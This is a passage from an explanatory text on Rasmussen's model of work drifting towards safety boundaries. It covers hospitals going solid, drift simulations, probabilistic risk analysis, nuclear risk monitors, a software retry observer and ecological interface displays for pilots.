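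The disagreement affects what a visible boundary could achieve. If people are returning to a level of risk they prefer, seeing the boundary better may only help them reach that level more efficiently, and lasting improvement depends on getting them to want less risk. If they are responding to how the process behaves as they control it, a designer can make them safer by giving them earlier signs that control is weakening and more room to recover. Rasmussen's proposal can work only if the second explanation is at least partly true.

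### Going solid

In *'Going solid'*, Rasmussen and the physician Richard Cook applied the diagram to hospitals (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005). They describe a hospital's current way of working as an operating point and add another line, the marginal boundary, which marks the limit of what the organisation considers acceptable. Staff who notice that they have crossed this boundary pull back at once and may report a near miss.

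Only accidents show for certain where the real boundary is, so the accepted limit depends a good deal on recent history. A painful and well-publicised accident moves it sharply inwards. During a long period without one, it tends to creep outwards, because people cross it, nothing happens, and the old limit starts to look over-cautious. Cook and Rasmussen call these crossings "flirting with the margin". A run of safe crossings is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if each one carries a 1% chance of an accident, a hospital has about a 60% chance of making 50 of them without an accident.

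The danger of working near the limit depends on how far the operating point can jump. A hospital that works close to its limit but changes in small steps may be safer than one that usually works further away but sometimes makes a large, sudden jump. "Going solid" refers to such a jump. The term comes from nuclear slang for a boiler that has filled completely with water. Steam in a boiler cushions changes in pressure, and without it the boiler behaves quite differently and is hard to control.

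Spare beds in a hospital provide slack, as the steam does. If intensive care is full, the recovery room can look after a patient for a few hours. One large American hospital had lost this slack when a surgical team finished an operation and rang the recovery room, which had no space. One of the patients there should have been in intensive care, but intensive care was also full. A patient in intensive care was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the bed there was occupied by someone ready to go home, who was waiting for a relative to collect him. The operating theatre was therefore held up until the relative arrived. The hospital was without slack for about five weeks.

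Staff adapted to the bed shortage in ways that made it worse. To delay a new admission, someone on a ward might report that a bed was being cleaned. In intensive care, a doctor could keep a recovered patient in a bed to reserve it for someone due to have surgery. Each trick helped the person who used it, but together they kept the hospital full. It had also become routine to start operations before a bed was available, on the expectation that one would be. In one case, the expected intensive-care bed became unavailable after the team had anaesthetised the patient, and they had to cancel the operation.

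A hospital that is always full spreads its fixed costs over more patients, so the cost gradient pushes hospitals to become full and stay full. Cook and Rasmussen sorted existing safety work into efforts to weaken or oppose the gradients, to tighten the accepted limit, and to move the accident boundary further away. They doubted that using information technology to move the boundary would bring lasting gains, partly because the accepted limit can creep outwards and use up the new space. They found little or no work on locating a hospital's current operating point or making its jumps smaller. Their argument relies on observed cases; nobody yet knew how to measure the operating point.

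### Simulating the drift

A simulation can at least show whether the mechanism is consistent and what follows from it. Morrison and Wears (2021) built the first version of the simulation described here, and *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) extended it to shipping companies.

Morrison and Wears reduced the diagram to one vertical scale, with greater safety towards the top, and combined the economic and workload boundaries into one. Safety pressure pushes the operating point up and efficiency pressure pushes it down. The limits change with experience. When practice dips below the accepted safety limit without an accident, the limit moves down. This leaves the operating point further from the limit, so safety pressure weakens, the point sinks, and the next dip can go deeper. The efficiency target becomes more demanding in the same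 way, because a company that has managed with less comes to expect that it can.

Nizar and colleagues treated workload separately again, because shore managers and seafarers experience it differently. When managers demand more efficiency, the crew's workload rises, and the crew take shortcuts that they may not report. The simulation compared companies whose managers see only part of this movement towards the boundary with companies whose managers see all of it and take it into account. Over 15 simulated years, with 100 runs of each kind, the partly informed companies averaged 13.1 accidents and the fully informed ones 7.8, about 41% fewer. Over a single year the averages were 0.40 and 0.26, but individual runs varied too much for the difference to mean much.

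These figures don't show how many accidents a real fleet would have. The quantities have no units, their values are assumptions, and Nizar and colleagues tested the model only with extreme scenarios. Some of the benefit is also built into the model, because its informed managers always use what they learn, while a real company might receive the same reports and not change its schedules.

The informed managers see the crew's actual practice, but they don't know where the real boundary is and still work from an accepted limit that gradually shifts. The simulation therefore covers one part of Rasmussen's measuring problem. The accidents that still happen in it suggest that knowing one's own position is of limited help when the position of the hazard is uncertain.

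### A worked example

A much simpler model can illustrate how a hidden boundary compares with a visible one. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from any of the works above.

Suppose a team starts *d* = 10 units from a boundary it cannot see. Pressure to reduce cost and effort moves its practice towards the boundary by an average of *v* = 0.1 units a week. Ordinary variation also moves practice randomly in both directions. The size of this movement is *s* = 1 unit per square-root week, so it typically shifts practice by about one unit in a week and about two in four weeks. The team takes *d*/*v* = 100 weeks on average to cross the boundary, but crossing times vary widely, and half of such teams will have crossed by about week 68.

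Doubling the margin to 20 doubles the average time to 200 weeks. A safety campaign that halves the drift has the same effect, but only while the campaign lasts.

Now let the team see the boundary and aim to stay at a distance *g* = 5, half the original margin. Whenever practice moves away from that target in either direction, the team brings it back at a rate of *c* = 0.5 units a week, after allowing for the drift. The average time to a crossing is

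(*s*²/*c*²) × (exp(2*cg*/*s*²) − 1) − *g*/*c*

which comes to about 580 weeks. The team works closer to the boundary and lasts almost six times as long as it did with a hidden one. In the formula, skill and distance multiply each other inside an exponential, so small changes in either can have large effects.

| Situation | Average time to crossing |
|---|---|
| Hidden boundary, margin of 10 | 100 weeks |
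| Hidden boundary, margin of 20 | 200 weeks |
| Visible boundary, target 5 units away | about 580 weeks |
| The same, with weaker correction (*c* = 0.2) | about 135 weeks |
| The same, with full correction but variation of 1.5 | about 64 weeks |
| The same, with full correction and normal variation, but a boundary marked 2 units too far out | about 70 weeks |

In the model, a team that sees the boundary but corrects weakly does only a little better than one that cannot see it. This matches Rasmussen's insistence on coping skills.

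Larger variation is even more damaging to the team with the visible boundary, although it leaves the average for the team with the hidden boundary at 100 weeks. A team that stays close to a limit depends on its movements being small. A hospital that goes solid is therefore in trouble, because it has little margin left just as its operating point begins to jump.

In the last row, the team aims to stay five units from the boundary but actually works three units from it. It crosses sooner on average than a team that can't see the boundary, because it has given up a large margin to rely on a mark that is wrong. Marking the boundary about 1.7 units too far away is enough to cancel the advantage of seeing it. Marking it 2 units too close would raise the average time before crossing to roughly 4,370 weeks. This doesn't justify cautious marking on its own, because the model leaves out any drawback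 of working further from the boundary. In a real workplace, people who discover that the mark is too cautious may also stop believing it.

Several assumptions favour the visible boundary. The team never gets tired or distracted, and it reacts immediately. Its correction is as strong beside the boundary as anywhere else, whereas control is already weakening in a real recovery zone. Its target also stays at five units. If the team began aiming for three after quiet years, as marginal creep would suggest, it would have the same 70 weeks as the team with the misplaced mark.

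The hidden case is probably too pessimistic in assuming that the team gets no warning before it crosses the boundary. Real operators often get some warning, such as a near miss or a strange noise, and pull back. The model also treats every crossing as final, which rules out recovery. Which case ranks higher depends on numbers that someone would have to measure in a particular workplace, especially the gap between the marked boundary and the real one.

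## Finding where the boundary lies

How people find a boundary depends on how often crossing it causes an accident and how much damage follows. Rasmussen sorted hazards into three classes on a chart that plots the frequency of accidents against the loss per accident. The line on the chart slopes steadily downwards, because a mature society seems to accept accidents that cause ten times the loss only if they happen about a tenth as often.

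### Three classes of hazard

Falls, cuts and similar injuries at work are frequent and small, and they come from very many different activities. Companies manage them statistically, by counting injuries that cause lost working time and looking for patterns. This works only with large numbers. If a firm has 100 such injuries a year, chance alone typically moves the figure by about ten, so a drop to 60 is good evidence of improvement. A firm with four injuries could easily have two the next year by luck. Statistics also measure average safety but don't locate a boundary. They can show that ladders injure more people than hand tools do, but not how far a particular ladder can lean before it slips.

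Hotel fires, train collisions and aircraft crashes are rarer and more serious. There are too few for reliable statistics, but investigators can study each one, and designers then add a defence against what went wrong. Managers check that those defences stay in place. This method finds the boundary one accident at a time, and only at points that somebody has already crossed.

Analysts have to predict how the rarest and worst accidents, such as a nuclear reactor meltdown, could happen and how likely they are, because waiting to learn from the first one would be too dangerous. Rasmussen thought they could do this for power stations and chemical plants, where the layout of pipes, tanks and barriers limits how an accident can unfold. In 1997 he wrote that making the boundary explicit was still a research problem for less structured kinds of work. Some safety researchers doubt that it can be done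 at all.

Most workplaces have more than one class of hazard. A refinery might use injury counts to manage cuts and burns, past fires to decide where to put sprinklers, and predictive analysis to prevent a large explosion. So a good record on cuts is no evidence that the plant is far from an explosion. Rasmussen also noted that industry had begun to call for a policy of tolerating no accidents, which would require predictive analysis for hazards that companies had so far managed from experience.

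### A limit set by physics

Some boundaries in process plants are fairly easy to calculate, because they depend on a few quantities that instruments can measure. Suppose a chemical reaction gives off heat in a vessel, and water flowing through a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. The reaction produces 20 kilowatts of heat at 60°C, doubling with every ten-degree rise. The water is at 40°C, and the jacket removes 2 kilowatts for each degree the vessel is hotter than the water.

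At 70°C the reaction produces 40 kilowatts of heat and the jacket removes 60, so the vessel cools. At 90°C the reaction produces 160 and the jacket removes 100, so the vessel gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction and heats it further. The boundary is 80°C, where production and removal are equal, because above that temperature the jacket can no longer cool the vessel.

An engineer would set the operating limit lower. If the thermometer may read two degrees too low, and the temperature may rise another eight degrees before the operator's response takes effect, the limit should be 70°C.

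The boundary also depends on the temperature of the cooling water. If the water warms to 50°C on a hot day, heat production equals heat removal at 70°C, and an operator who works up to the usual limit has no margin. With water at 51°C, the reaction produces more heat than the jacket removes at every vessel temperature. The operator therefore needs a limit for the water as well as the vessel, or a display that calculates the boundary from both.

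### Probabilistic risk analysis

The calculation for the vessel assumes that the cooling works, but pumps can fail. Probabilistic risk analysis estimates how often such a failure will lead to an accident. Analysts build a model of the plant, trace what would happen if various faults occurred together, and pick out the combinations that end in an accident. They then use records of the individual faults to calculate how likely each combination is.

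Suppose the vessel's cooling fails once every two years on average. Either of two protections can then prevent an explosion. One injects a chemical that stops the reaction, and the other drains the vessel into a tank of cold water. An explosion happens only if the cooling fails while both are out of action.

Each protection develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average. Staff test it monthly, so a fault lasts about 15 days before they find it, and the repair takes another three. The protection is therefore out of action for about 18 days in ten years, or 0.5% of the time. If the two protections fail independently, both are out of action for 0.5% of 0.5% of the time, or 1/40,000. With a cooling failure every two years, an explosion should occur about once in 80,000 years.

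In symbols, the yearly frequency of explosions is approximately

*f* × [*λ*(*T*/2 + *r*)]²

where *f* is the yearly number of cooling failures, *λ* is the yearly number of faults in each protection, *T* is the time between tests and *r* is the repair time, both in years. The result depends heavily on what the analyst assumed about maintenance, as the table shows. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others.

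| What happens in the plant | Average time between explosions |
|---|---|
| Everything is as the analyst assumed | about 80,000 years |
| Repairs take 30 days instead of three | about 13,000 years |
| One fault in ten disables both protections at once | about 3,850 years |
| Staff test once a year instead of monthly | about 770 years |

A single fault might disable both protections, for example if a technician adjusts both with the same faulty gauge. Their failures are then not independent, and even a small share of such faults will disable both protections more often than separate faults that happen to coincide.

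None of these changes would show in the plant's output. Rasmussen cited an industry body's argument that a plant is probably safe if it runs smoothly and is rarely out of service. He replied that smooth running was necessary for safety but not sufficient.

He concluded that once a regulator has accepted a plant based on a risk analysis, the assumptions in the analysis become specifications for running it. Suppose the regulator in the example accepts one explosion in 10,000 years. Staff can then leave up to 97 days between tests if repairs take three days, but only 43 if repairs take 30. For a maintenance planner, these combinations of test interval and repair time are the boundary. It is a limit of accepted risk, so a planner who lets the interval slip to 100 days will see no effect.

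People can respect these assumptions only if they know them. Rasmussen complained that analysts did not write their documents for people planning operations and maintenance. He also called identifying hazards "an art". Analysts had rigorous methods for studying a given chain of events, but their choice of chains depended largely on their experience and imagination, especially where human actions were involved.

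Analysts may also leave out an assumption because it seems too obvious to mention. Rasmussen's example was the statement that a short-circuit caused a house fire. People who live in wooden houses with open wiring will accept this as a full explanation, but those in brick houses will want to know why the fuse didn't blow and what there was to burn. Similarly, a designer may assume that a test crew always has two people and not record the assumption. Staff at a plant in another country may then send one person without knowing that this affects the calculated risk.

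### Risk monitors

Rasmussen wanted companies to keep the analysis "live" by updating it with data from the running plant. He expected this to be much simpler than the original analysis, because staff could measure how well operators and managers performed instead of having to predict it.

Nuclear plants already had risk monitors, which did part of this. Like the program Rasmussen and Batstone described, the monitors recalculate a plant's risk when equipment goes out of service. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers* (2005) date the first ones to 1988 and count more than 110 in operation by the end of 2003.

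The risk monitor starts from the plant's probabilistic risk analysis. An ordinary analysis includes an average for how often each pump or generator is out of service for maintenance. Moreno, Tirsun and Trull (2019) explain in *Implementation of Risk Monitor at a U.S. Nuclear Power Plant* that the monitor sets these averages to zero because the user enters which equipment is out of service at the time. Users can also enter conditions that make an accident more likely to start, such as a storm that could cut off the plant's outside power supply.

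*Use of Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Configuration Risk Management* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese plant where the monitor reads equipment status from the plant's computers and recalculates the risk whenever that status changes. Operators see the current risk as a number and a colour, a curve of how that risk has changed, the state of each safety function, and a ranking of equipment by its current importance. They can use the ranking to decide which repair to do first or which pump to keep other workers away from.

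The main number is the core damage frequency, which is how many accidents that damage the reactor core the plant could expect per year if it stayed in its present state. To find the risk from a temporary outage, the program multiplies the increase in this frequency by the length of the outage:

added probability = increase in yearly frequency × hours ÷ 8,760

Suppose taking a pump out of service adds 4 in 100,000 to the yearly frequency of core damage. The added probability reaches one in a million after 219 hours, or about nine days.

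The Chinese plant uses that figure to decide how long equipment may stay out of service. The display turns yellow when the core damage frequency reaches twice its normal level. The monitor then calculates how long it would take for the added probability of core damage to reach one in a million, and for that of a large early release of radioactivity to reach one in ten million. The shorter of these two times is the limit. Staff can extend it up to tenfold if they assess the risk and take measures to control it. If the core damage frequency reaches one in a thousand per year, the display turns red and operators must immediately shut down the reactor if it is running.

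American plants use similar thresholds for planned maintenance. *Technical Basis for Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026), by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), refers to an industry guideline under which normal work controls are enough if the added probability of core damage is below one in a million. From that point, staff have to take extra measures, such as working through the night to finish sooner or stopping other work near the backup equipment. They should not voluntarily go above one in 100,000. The federal rule behind the guideline requires plants to assess and manage the risk but does not forbid taking it, so staff can choose how to schedule the work, much as Rasmussen wanted.

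Moreno and colleagues give an example of such a choice. A planner had scheduled maintenance on two pumps at the same time, one that feeds water to the steam generators and one that cools other equipment, and the monitor showed yellow. When the planner scheduled one pump after the other, the monitor stayed green. Separating the jobs can reduce risk, because some accidents become possible only when both pumps are out. But twenty green jobs in a row may add more risk over a year than one short yellow one, and a planner who looks only at the colour won't notice.

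Software that directly shows the accumulated risk addresses part of this problem. EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, describes a monitor that can warn operators that the plant will be "yellow at" a particular time and date, so they can see that an outage has a deadline even though nothing in the plant is changing.

### Where a risk monitor misleads

A monitor's result is only as complete as the list of work and equipment people give it. In an invented case that the NRC uses to train its inspectors, a plant expects to have several pieces of equipment out of service for 100 hours and calculates an added core damage probability of about one in 100,000. Its staff have left out maintenance on a set of batteries and on the switchyard that connects the plant to the grid. Contractors are also using cranes near the switchyard, and missing parts delay the work by 18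 hours. The correct figure is 8.2 in 100,000. Nearly all the difference comes from the work staff left out, since the delay alone would have added only 18%.

Other gaps are in the program. At the plant that Moreno and colleagues describe, the monitor's model for normal operation did not include high winds or floods. The plant's two reactors had separate models that were not linked, so when staff marked a shared system as out of service in one, they had to remember to change the other. *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026), the NRC's companion procedure for inspectors, mentions tools that ignore changes in how often accidents start and tools that do not match the plant's own risk analysis.

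A more basic problem is that a monitor can miss hidden faults, such as a closed valve on a standby pump. It counts equipment as available unless a person or a sensor reports otherwise, so it can't replace regular tests.

The meaning of each colour also differs between plants. EPRI (2003) found that American plants varied in their risk criteria, thresholds for each category and models. An operator who moves to another plant may therefore find that yellow indicates a different level of risk.

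A monitor is most reliable for comparing two plans for the same plant, because many errors in the model affect both plans equally. The absolute figure, which determines the allowed time, is less certain. An allowed time of 219 hours is meant to stop many small risks from adding up, and the plant is no more dangerous in hour 220 than in hour 218.

### Mapping the workplace

Probabilistic risk analysis covers the chains of events that analysts have thought of. Work domain analysis describes the workplace itself, including its purpose, functions and equipment. Like the maps that Vicente contrasted with directions, it shows the constraints on action rather than a sequence of steps. *Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, 2005) sets out a five-level method, which the table applies to the reaction vessel.

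| Level | Example for the vessel |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Make the product without harming anyone |
| Values and priorities | Cost, yield, distance from the temperature boundary |
| General functions | Remove heat, stop the reaction in an emergency |
| Physical processes | Water flow, heat transfer through the jacket |
| Physical objects | Pumps, pipes, jacket, drain valve |

Moving down a level shows how the plant does something, and moving up shows why. If the cooling pump stops, an operator can move up to its function, removing heat, and then look down for other equipment that could do the same. Perhaps the fire main could supply water to the jacket. This works only if the analyst included the fire main in the map.

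Constraints can be causal, coming from physical laws, or intentional, coming from rules, values and people's aims. Suppose a household earns $500 a week, spends $450 and wants to save money. Naikar and colleagues point out that one member can then predict how another will respond to a hobby that costs $100 a week. But unlike a wall, the budget can't physically stop anyone. An analyst can find causal constraints by measuring and calculating, but finding intentional ones requires asking people and watching what they do, and those people may disagree or change their minds.

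The map can show that the jacket has to remove heat, but the boundary itself, 80°C for the vessel, comes from a separate calculation. Naikar and colleagues say that the resources of a workplace stay the same from one situation to the next, which makes the map useful in unexpected events. This is doubtful for a plant under maintenance, where a pump on the map may be dismantled. Operators need a current list of what is available, as they do for a risk monitor.

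The method was also hard to learn. According to Naikar and colleagues, it was generally used only by people who had helped develop it or could work alongside an expert, and its two main textbooks seemed to differ on whether the map should include activities. *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* uses examples from power plants to argue that the levels have methodological and conceptual problems. Designers have nonetheless used such maps widely, mainly to decide what a display should show.

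### A declared boundary in software

Software has few physical limits that an operator can see, so engineers often declare their own. Krasnovsky (2026) tried to measure drift towards these declared limits in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*. He built a program, which he calls an observer, to give engineers evidence for pausing or revising a series of changes before the software crosses a limit.

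The test case was retries. When one part of an online service calls another and gets no answer, it can try again. This often succeeds, but each retry adds work, and if many parts retry at once, they can overload the service. Krasnovsky's observer counted first attempts and retries for two groups of calls in a demonstration online shop, one for catalogue data and one for currency data. It compared the share of attempts that were retries with a declared maximum. It also kept earlier measurements, so it could report how far the mix of work had moved from a starting point, in which direction, and which limit the mix would reach first if it kept moving that way.

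Krasnovsky recorded eight runs, each with 19 periods of ten seconds. He introduced scripted faults, raised the permitted number of attempts from two to three, and changed the limits. He also split, replaced and merged components, because a counter can lose its meaning when someone reorganises the software it measures. Third attempts succeeded for 667 calls that had failed twice, so the extra work was useful, as local adaptations usually are in Rasmussen's account.

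He compared three versions of the observer on the same 362 assessments. The version that kept its original list of components could make only 129 of them, and in 48 of those it misjudged whether the software was within its limit. The other two kept track of the reorganisations, and each made 304 assessments, all correct. One used simple percentages and the other a more complex mathematical description of the whole mix of work. Since they did equally well, the improvement came from keeping the component list up to date and not from the mathematics.

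In two of the runs, retries made up 16.7% of catalogue attempts, well below a limit of 50%. The share had just fallen to that level in one run and risen to it in the other. An engineer who saw only the current figure would treat them alike, although only one was heading for the limit. Krasnovsky then lowered the limit to 20% for the second case, which cut the margin from 33.3 percentage points to 3.3 even though the software behaved exactly as before. A record that doesn't separate changes in the limit from changes in the software's behaviour could make a stricter policy look like drift.

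In a separate experiment, Krasnovsky gradually shifted processor time between 11 components in 250 runs. Measuring the ratios between components revealed the shift about 50 seconds sooner on average than measuring their raw shares. In matching runs where nothing had changed, the ratios raised nine false alarms and the raw shares raised six. When a stricter threshold made the false alarms equal, the ratios still revealed the shift about 39 seconds sooner.

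Krasnovsky acknowledges that he has not established a connection between the retry limits and service failure. He also has not tested whether the projected path towards a limit predicts what the software will do. The observer can therefore measure the distance to a declared boundary, but nobody yet knows how far the declared boundary is from the real one. Krasnovsky plans to compare possible limits with actual service failures under varied workloads, then test those limits on new runs.

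The share of attempts that can safely be retries depends on the workload. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 attempts a second before it starts to fail. If users make 600 calls a second, there is room for 400 retries, or 40% of all attempts. If they make 900 calls, there is room for only 100 retries, or 10%. A declared limit of 20% is cautious at 600 calls a second but too high at 900, when the service would fail while the observer still reported a margin. Krasnovsky's observer also records total attempts, so engineers could use its data to set a limit that changes with demand. They would first have to find out what the service can handle, for example by loading a test copy until it fails.

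## Showing the boundary to the person in control

After an engineer works out where a boundary lies, the operator still needs to see it while working. Drivers can see much of theirs through the windscreen. Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, described driving as steering within a "field of safe travel", the area ahead that the car can enter without hitting anything. Kerbs, parked cars and oncoming traffic form its edges. The field contains a minimum stopping zone, the distance the car needs to stop, which lengthens with speed. Drivers can speed up until this zone nearly fills the field, when driving begins to feel dangerous.

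Pilots in cloud and plant operators have no such view. In *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) trace displays meant to provide one back to Gibson's ideas. They count the artificial horizon, which shows pilots whether they are flying level when they can't see the ground, as an early example. Control room panels typically contained all the necessary data, but their arrangement didn't show the relations between readings that determine whether a plant is under control.

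### Skills, rules and knowledge

How a display should present a boundary depends on how people use what they see. In 1983 Rasmussen distinguished three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour, like riding a bicycle, runs smoothly without conscious attention, and people usually can't explain how they do it. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which may come from experience, a colleague or a recipe. When no rule fits, the person must use knowledge-based behaviour, predicting what different plans would do from a mental model of how the system works.

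Most real tasks mix skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. A driver steers by skill, stops at a red light by rule, and needs knowledge to find another way home when a flood has closed the usual road.

An operator can also use a single reading at any of the levels. In the reaction vessel from the previous section, heat production overtakes cooling at 80°C. If the operator makes small changes to a valve to keep the thermometer's needle on a mark, the reading is what Rasmussen calls a signal. If the operator follows a rule to start a shutdown at 70°C, the reading is a sign. It is a symbol if the operator notices that the cooling water is unusually warm and works out that the vessel could run out of control below 80°C.

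Mistaking a sign for a symbol can be dangerous. In the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators judged how much water the cooling system held by the level in one vessel, the pressurizer. That rule worked as long as the water elsewhere in the system stayed liquid. During the accident, some of the coolant boiled, forming pockets of steam, so the level no longer indicated the amount of water. One operator later told Congress that he took the high reading to mean excess water because he was interpreting the gauge according to the emergency procedure. He added that hardly any of the plant's measurements directly showed what was happening.

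### Ecological interface design

An ecological interface is a display that shows the constraints on action directly, so that the operator can see what is possible and what is safe. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) set out how to build one in *Ecological Interface Design*. They were most concerned with events designers had not anticipated, because operators then have no procedure or automatic response to rely on.

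Their three principles correspond to the three levels of behaviour. To support skill, the display should let operators act directly on the objects it shows, and it should combine small details visually into larger patterns. To support rules, it should consistently match each cue to one constraint in the process, so that a rule of thumb still works in unusual conditions. At Three Mile Island, such a display would have shown the operators that the coolant had reached boiling conditions. To support knowledge, the display should lay out the plant at several levels, from its purpose down to its equipment, as a work domain analysis does.

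Vicente and Rasmussen describe a study in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people diagrams of the ways a system could fail, with some of the causes missing. People tended to overlook the missing causes, even when the researchers told them to consider causes that the diagram did not contain. Technical experts made the same mistake. In a similar study of management decisions, people with an incomplete diagram did worse than people with none. A display that omits a boundary may therefore make operators less likely to think of it.

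Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that the method has limits. Designers can only show constraints they know about, sensors are noisy, and no sensor exists for some of the quantities operators most want to see.

Their first test used DURESS, a simulated heating and water-flow process with two reservoirs. They built one display that showed only the component settings and the variables the operator had to control, and another that added information about the plant's functions. They reported preliminary support for their approach. The experiment tested only the principle about problem solving, so it doesn't show whether the other two principles work, or how close to a limit people choose to operate when they can see it.

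### From a five-mile rule to a picture

*Ecological Interface Design of a Tactical Airborne Separation Assistance Tool* (van Dam, Mulder and van Paassen, 2008) presents a display for pilots who have to keep their own distance from other aircraft instead of relying on air traffic control. The boundary is a minimum distance of five nautical miles between aircraft. Two aircraft are in conflict if their present courses will bring them closer than that within five minutes.

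Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot is flying north at 400 knots. Another aircraft, 20 nautical miles to the east and 20 to the north, is flying west at the same speed. Both will reach the same point in three minutes. An ordinary map shows where the two aircraft are, but because both are moving, the pilot can't easily see from it which change of course would keep them apart.

The calculation therefore starts with how the pilot's aircraft moves relative to the other one. Subtracting the other aircraft's velocity leaves a motion to the north-east at about 566 knots, straight towards it. Now draw a circle with a radius of five miles around the other aircraft, and two lines from the pilot's position that just touch the circle on either side. If the relative motion points anywhere between these lines, the aircraft will come too close. The angle between the middle of this wedge and each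 edge is

arcsin(5/*d*)

where *d* is the distance between the aircraft in nautical miles. At the present distance of 28.3 miles, it is about 10°.

Pilots choose their own speed and heading, not a relative motion, so the last step is to add the other aircraft's velocity back. This moves the wedge without changing its shape. Each point in the picture stands for a speed and heading the pilot could choose. An arrow marks the current choice, and the wedge covers all the choices that lead to a conflict. Van Dam and colleagues also limit the picture to speeds between the aircraft's lowest and highest, and to turns of at most 90°, because larger turns would take the aircraft away from its destination.

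To compare ways out of the wedge, they estimate how far each will take the aircraft from where it would otherwise have been:

deviation = change in velocity × time until the aircraft are closest

Velocity includes direction, so a turn at constant speed still counts as a change. If the aircraft in the example can fly at between 350 and 480 knots, the pilot has these options, among others:

| Manoeuvre | Speed | Deviation |
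|---|---|---|
| Turn 20° right | 400 knots | about 6 nautical miles |
| Turn 20° left | 400 knots | about 9 nautical miles |
| Turn 10° left and speed up | 464 knots | about 5 nautical miles |

The left turn at constant speed leaves the two aircraft flying in more similar directions, so they take longer to pass each other. Changing speed alone won't work, because the pilot would have to fly slower than 278 knots or faster than 575.

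An earlier design marked the forbidden headings as a band on the compass scale. In this example, the band would run from 20° left to 20° right at 400 knots, but from 10° left to 26° right at 464. The edges would move whenever the pilot changed speed, so a pilot looking at the band for 400 knots would not see that speeding up to 464 halves the left turn needed. Van Dam and colleagues therefore drew speed and heading together.

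The wedge also widens as the aircraft approach each other. If the pilot in the example waits one minute, the turn needed at constant speed grows from 20° to 31°, and after two minutes it is 64°. Even these figures understate the turn needed, because the calculation assumes that an aircraft can change speed and heading instantly.

Van Dam and colleagues hoped that the display would also help two pilots coordinate without talking. The geometry is symmetrical, so if each pilot heads for the nearest edge of the wedge, their manoeuvres will add up and each needs to manoeuvre only about half as much. However, the rule doesn't determine which edge to choose when both are equally near, as in the example.

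### Showing constraints or giving commands

A display can also give the pilot commands. In *Ecological Synthetic Vision Display to Support Pilot Terrain Awareness*, Borst, Mulder and van Paassen (2009) compared a display that gave commands for avoiding mountains with one that added overlays to a computer-drawn view of the ground ahead. Among other things, the overlays showed how steeply the aircraft could climb, so a pilot could see whether a ridge was too high to fly over. Pilots were more aware of the situation and made better decisions in unanticipated events with the overlays than with the commands.

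This fits Vicente and Rasmussen's argument, because a command can fail in situations its designer did not foresee. But studying constraints takes time, and pilots may have only seconds. Comans (2017), in *Visualizing Rules, Regulations, and Procedures in Ecological Information Systems*, found that pilots liked ecological displays for planning but usually preferred a plain command when they had to react quickly. He suggested drawing a recommended manoeuvre on top of the constraints, which would give pilots a quick answer and a way to check it.

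### The attraction of a visible limit

The main objection to ecological displays is that people who can see a boundary may choose to work close to it. Gibson and Crooks had noticed something similar in drivers with better brakes, who soon learn that they can stop in less time and then allow only the same relative margin as before. A display that shows exactly how steeply an aircraft can climb may likewise lead pilots to fly closer to that limit.

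Experiments gave some grounds for this worry. Comans recounts that when Borst, Mulder and van Paassen tested a terrain display in a 2010 study, collisions with terrain fell to zero. But pilots also flew significantly closer to the ground, which left less room for anything to go wrong.

Rijneveld and colleagues, also in 2010, tested a side-view display of terrain and traffic with 12 professional pilots. Half used an ordinary version and half used an ecological version with wedges like those of Van Dam and colleagues. The ecological group reported better awareness and a lower workload. They flew too close to other aircraft in three of 66 possible cases, against five with the ordinary display. But they entered the safety margin above the terrain in four of 42 possible cases, which the other group never did. Nobody crashed. These numbers are too small to establish that the display caused the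 difference, but the terrain result is in the direction critics would expect.

An aircraft that performs as expected will get over a ridge whether it clears it by 50 feet or 2,000. The extra height matters if an engine fails during the climb or the pilot meets an unexpected obstacle, so aviation rules require a minimum clearance.

### Physical limits and rules on the same display

In *Risk Perception in Ecological Information Systems* (2013), Comans, Borst and colleagues replied that the problem was what designers had chosen to show. Most ecological displays showed causal (physical) constraints but left out intentional ones, such as rules and procedures. If a display shows the mountain but not the required clearance above it, it is not surprising that pilots treat the mountain as the limit. Comans and colleagues proposed showing both kinds of constraint.

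In his thesis, Comans illustrates the difference between causal and intentional constraints with a car on a road that has water on both sides. The edges of the road and the car's top speed are both causal constraints, although a driver can cross the edge, with disastrous results, but can't exceed the top speed. The centre line and the speed limit are intentional constraints. A driver can cross the centre line to overtake, which adds some risk but doesn't necessarily cause an accident.

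The two kinds of constraint need different lines because an emergency may justify breaking a rule. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 could recover from a steep dive only by putting more stress on the aircraft than its design allowed, which damaged it but left it able to fly. A display that showed the design limit as impassable would have shown them no way to recover. Breaking rules can also make things worse. After a bird strike at Amsterdam in 2010, the pilots of a Royal Air Maroc aircraft misjudged its condition, turned at once instead of first climbing straight ahead, and flew over built-up areas at a height below some of the obstacles there. A display of both limits would not have corrected their misjudgement, but it might have made the risk of flying so low more obvious.

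The five-mile circle in Van Dam and colleagues' display is also an intentional constraint, set by separation rules. An aircraft takes up much less than a thousandth of one per cent of the space these rules protect around it, although the turbulence behind it makes the physically dangerous area larger. A pilot who can see only the circle may not know how much of the space inside it is usable in an emergency.

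### Comans's terrain experiment

Comans tested the idea with 16 pilots: seven recent graduates and nine commercial pilots with a business-jet background. They flew a simulated light aircraft that had entered the wrong fjord and was low on fuel, and they had to climb over surrounding terrain that rose to about 3,000 feet. Their map gave 4,000 feet as the minimum safe altitude, but Comans did not tell them to keep to it.

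The basic display showed the terrain, the aircraft's current path and the steepest climb it could sustain. The other version added an amber layer that extended 1,000 feet above the ground. Each pilot flew eight runs with the layer and eight without, in easy and hard situations.

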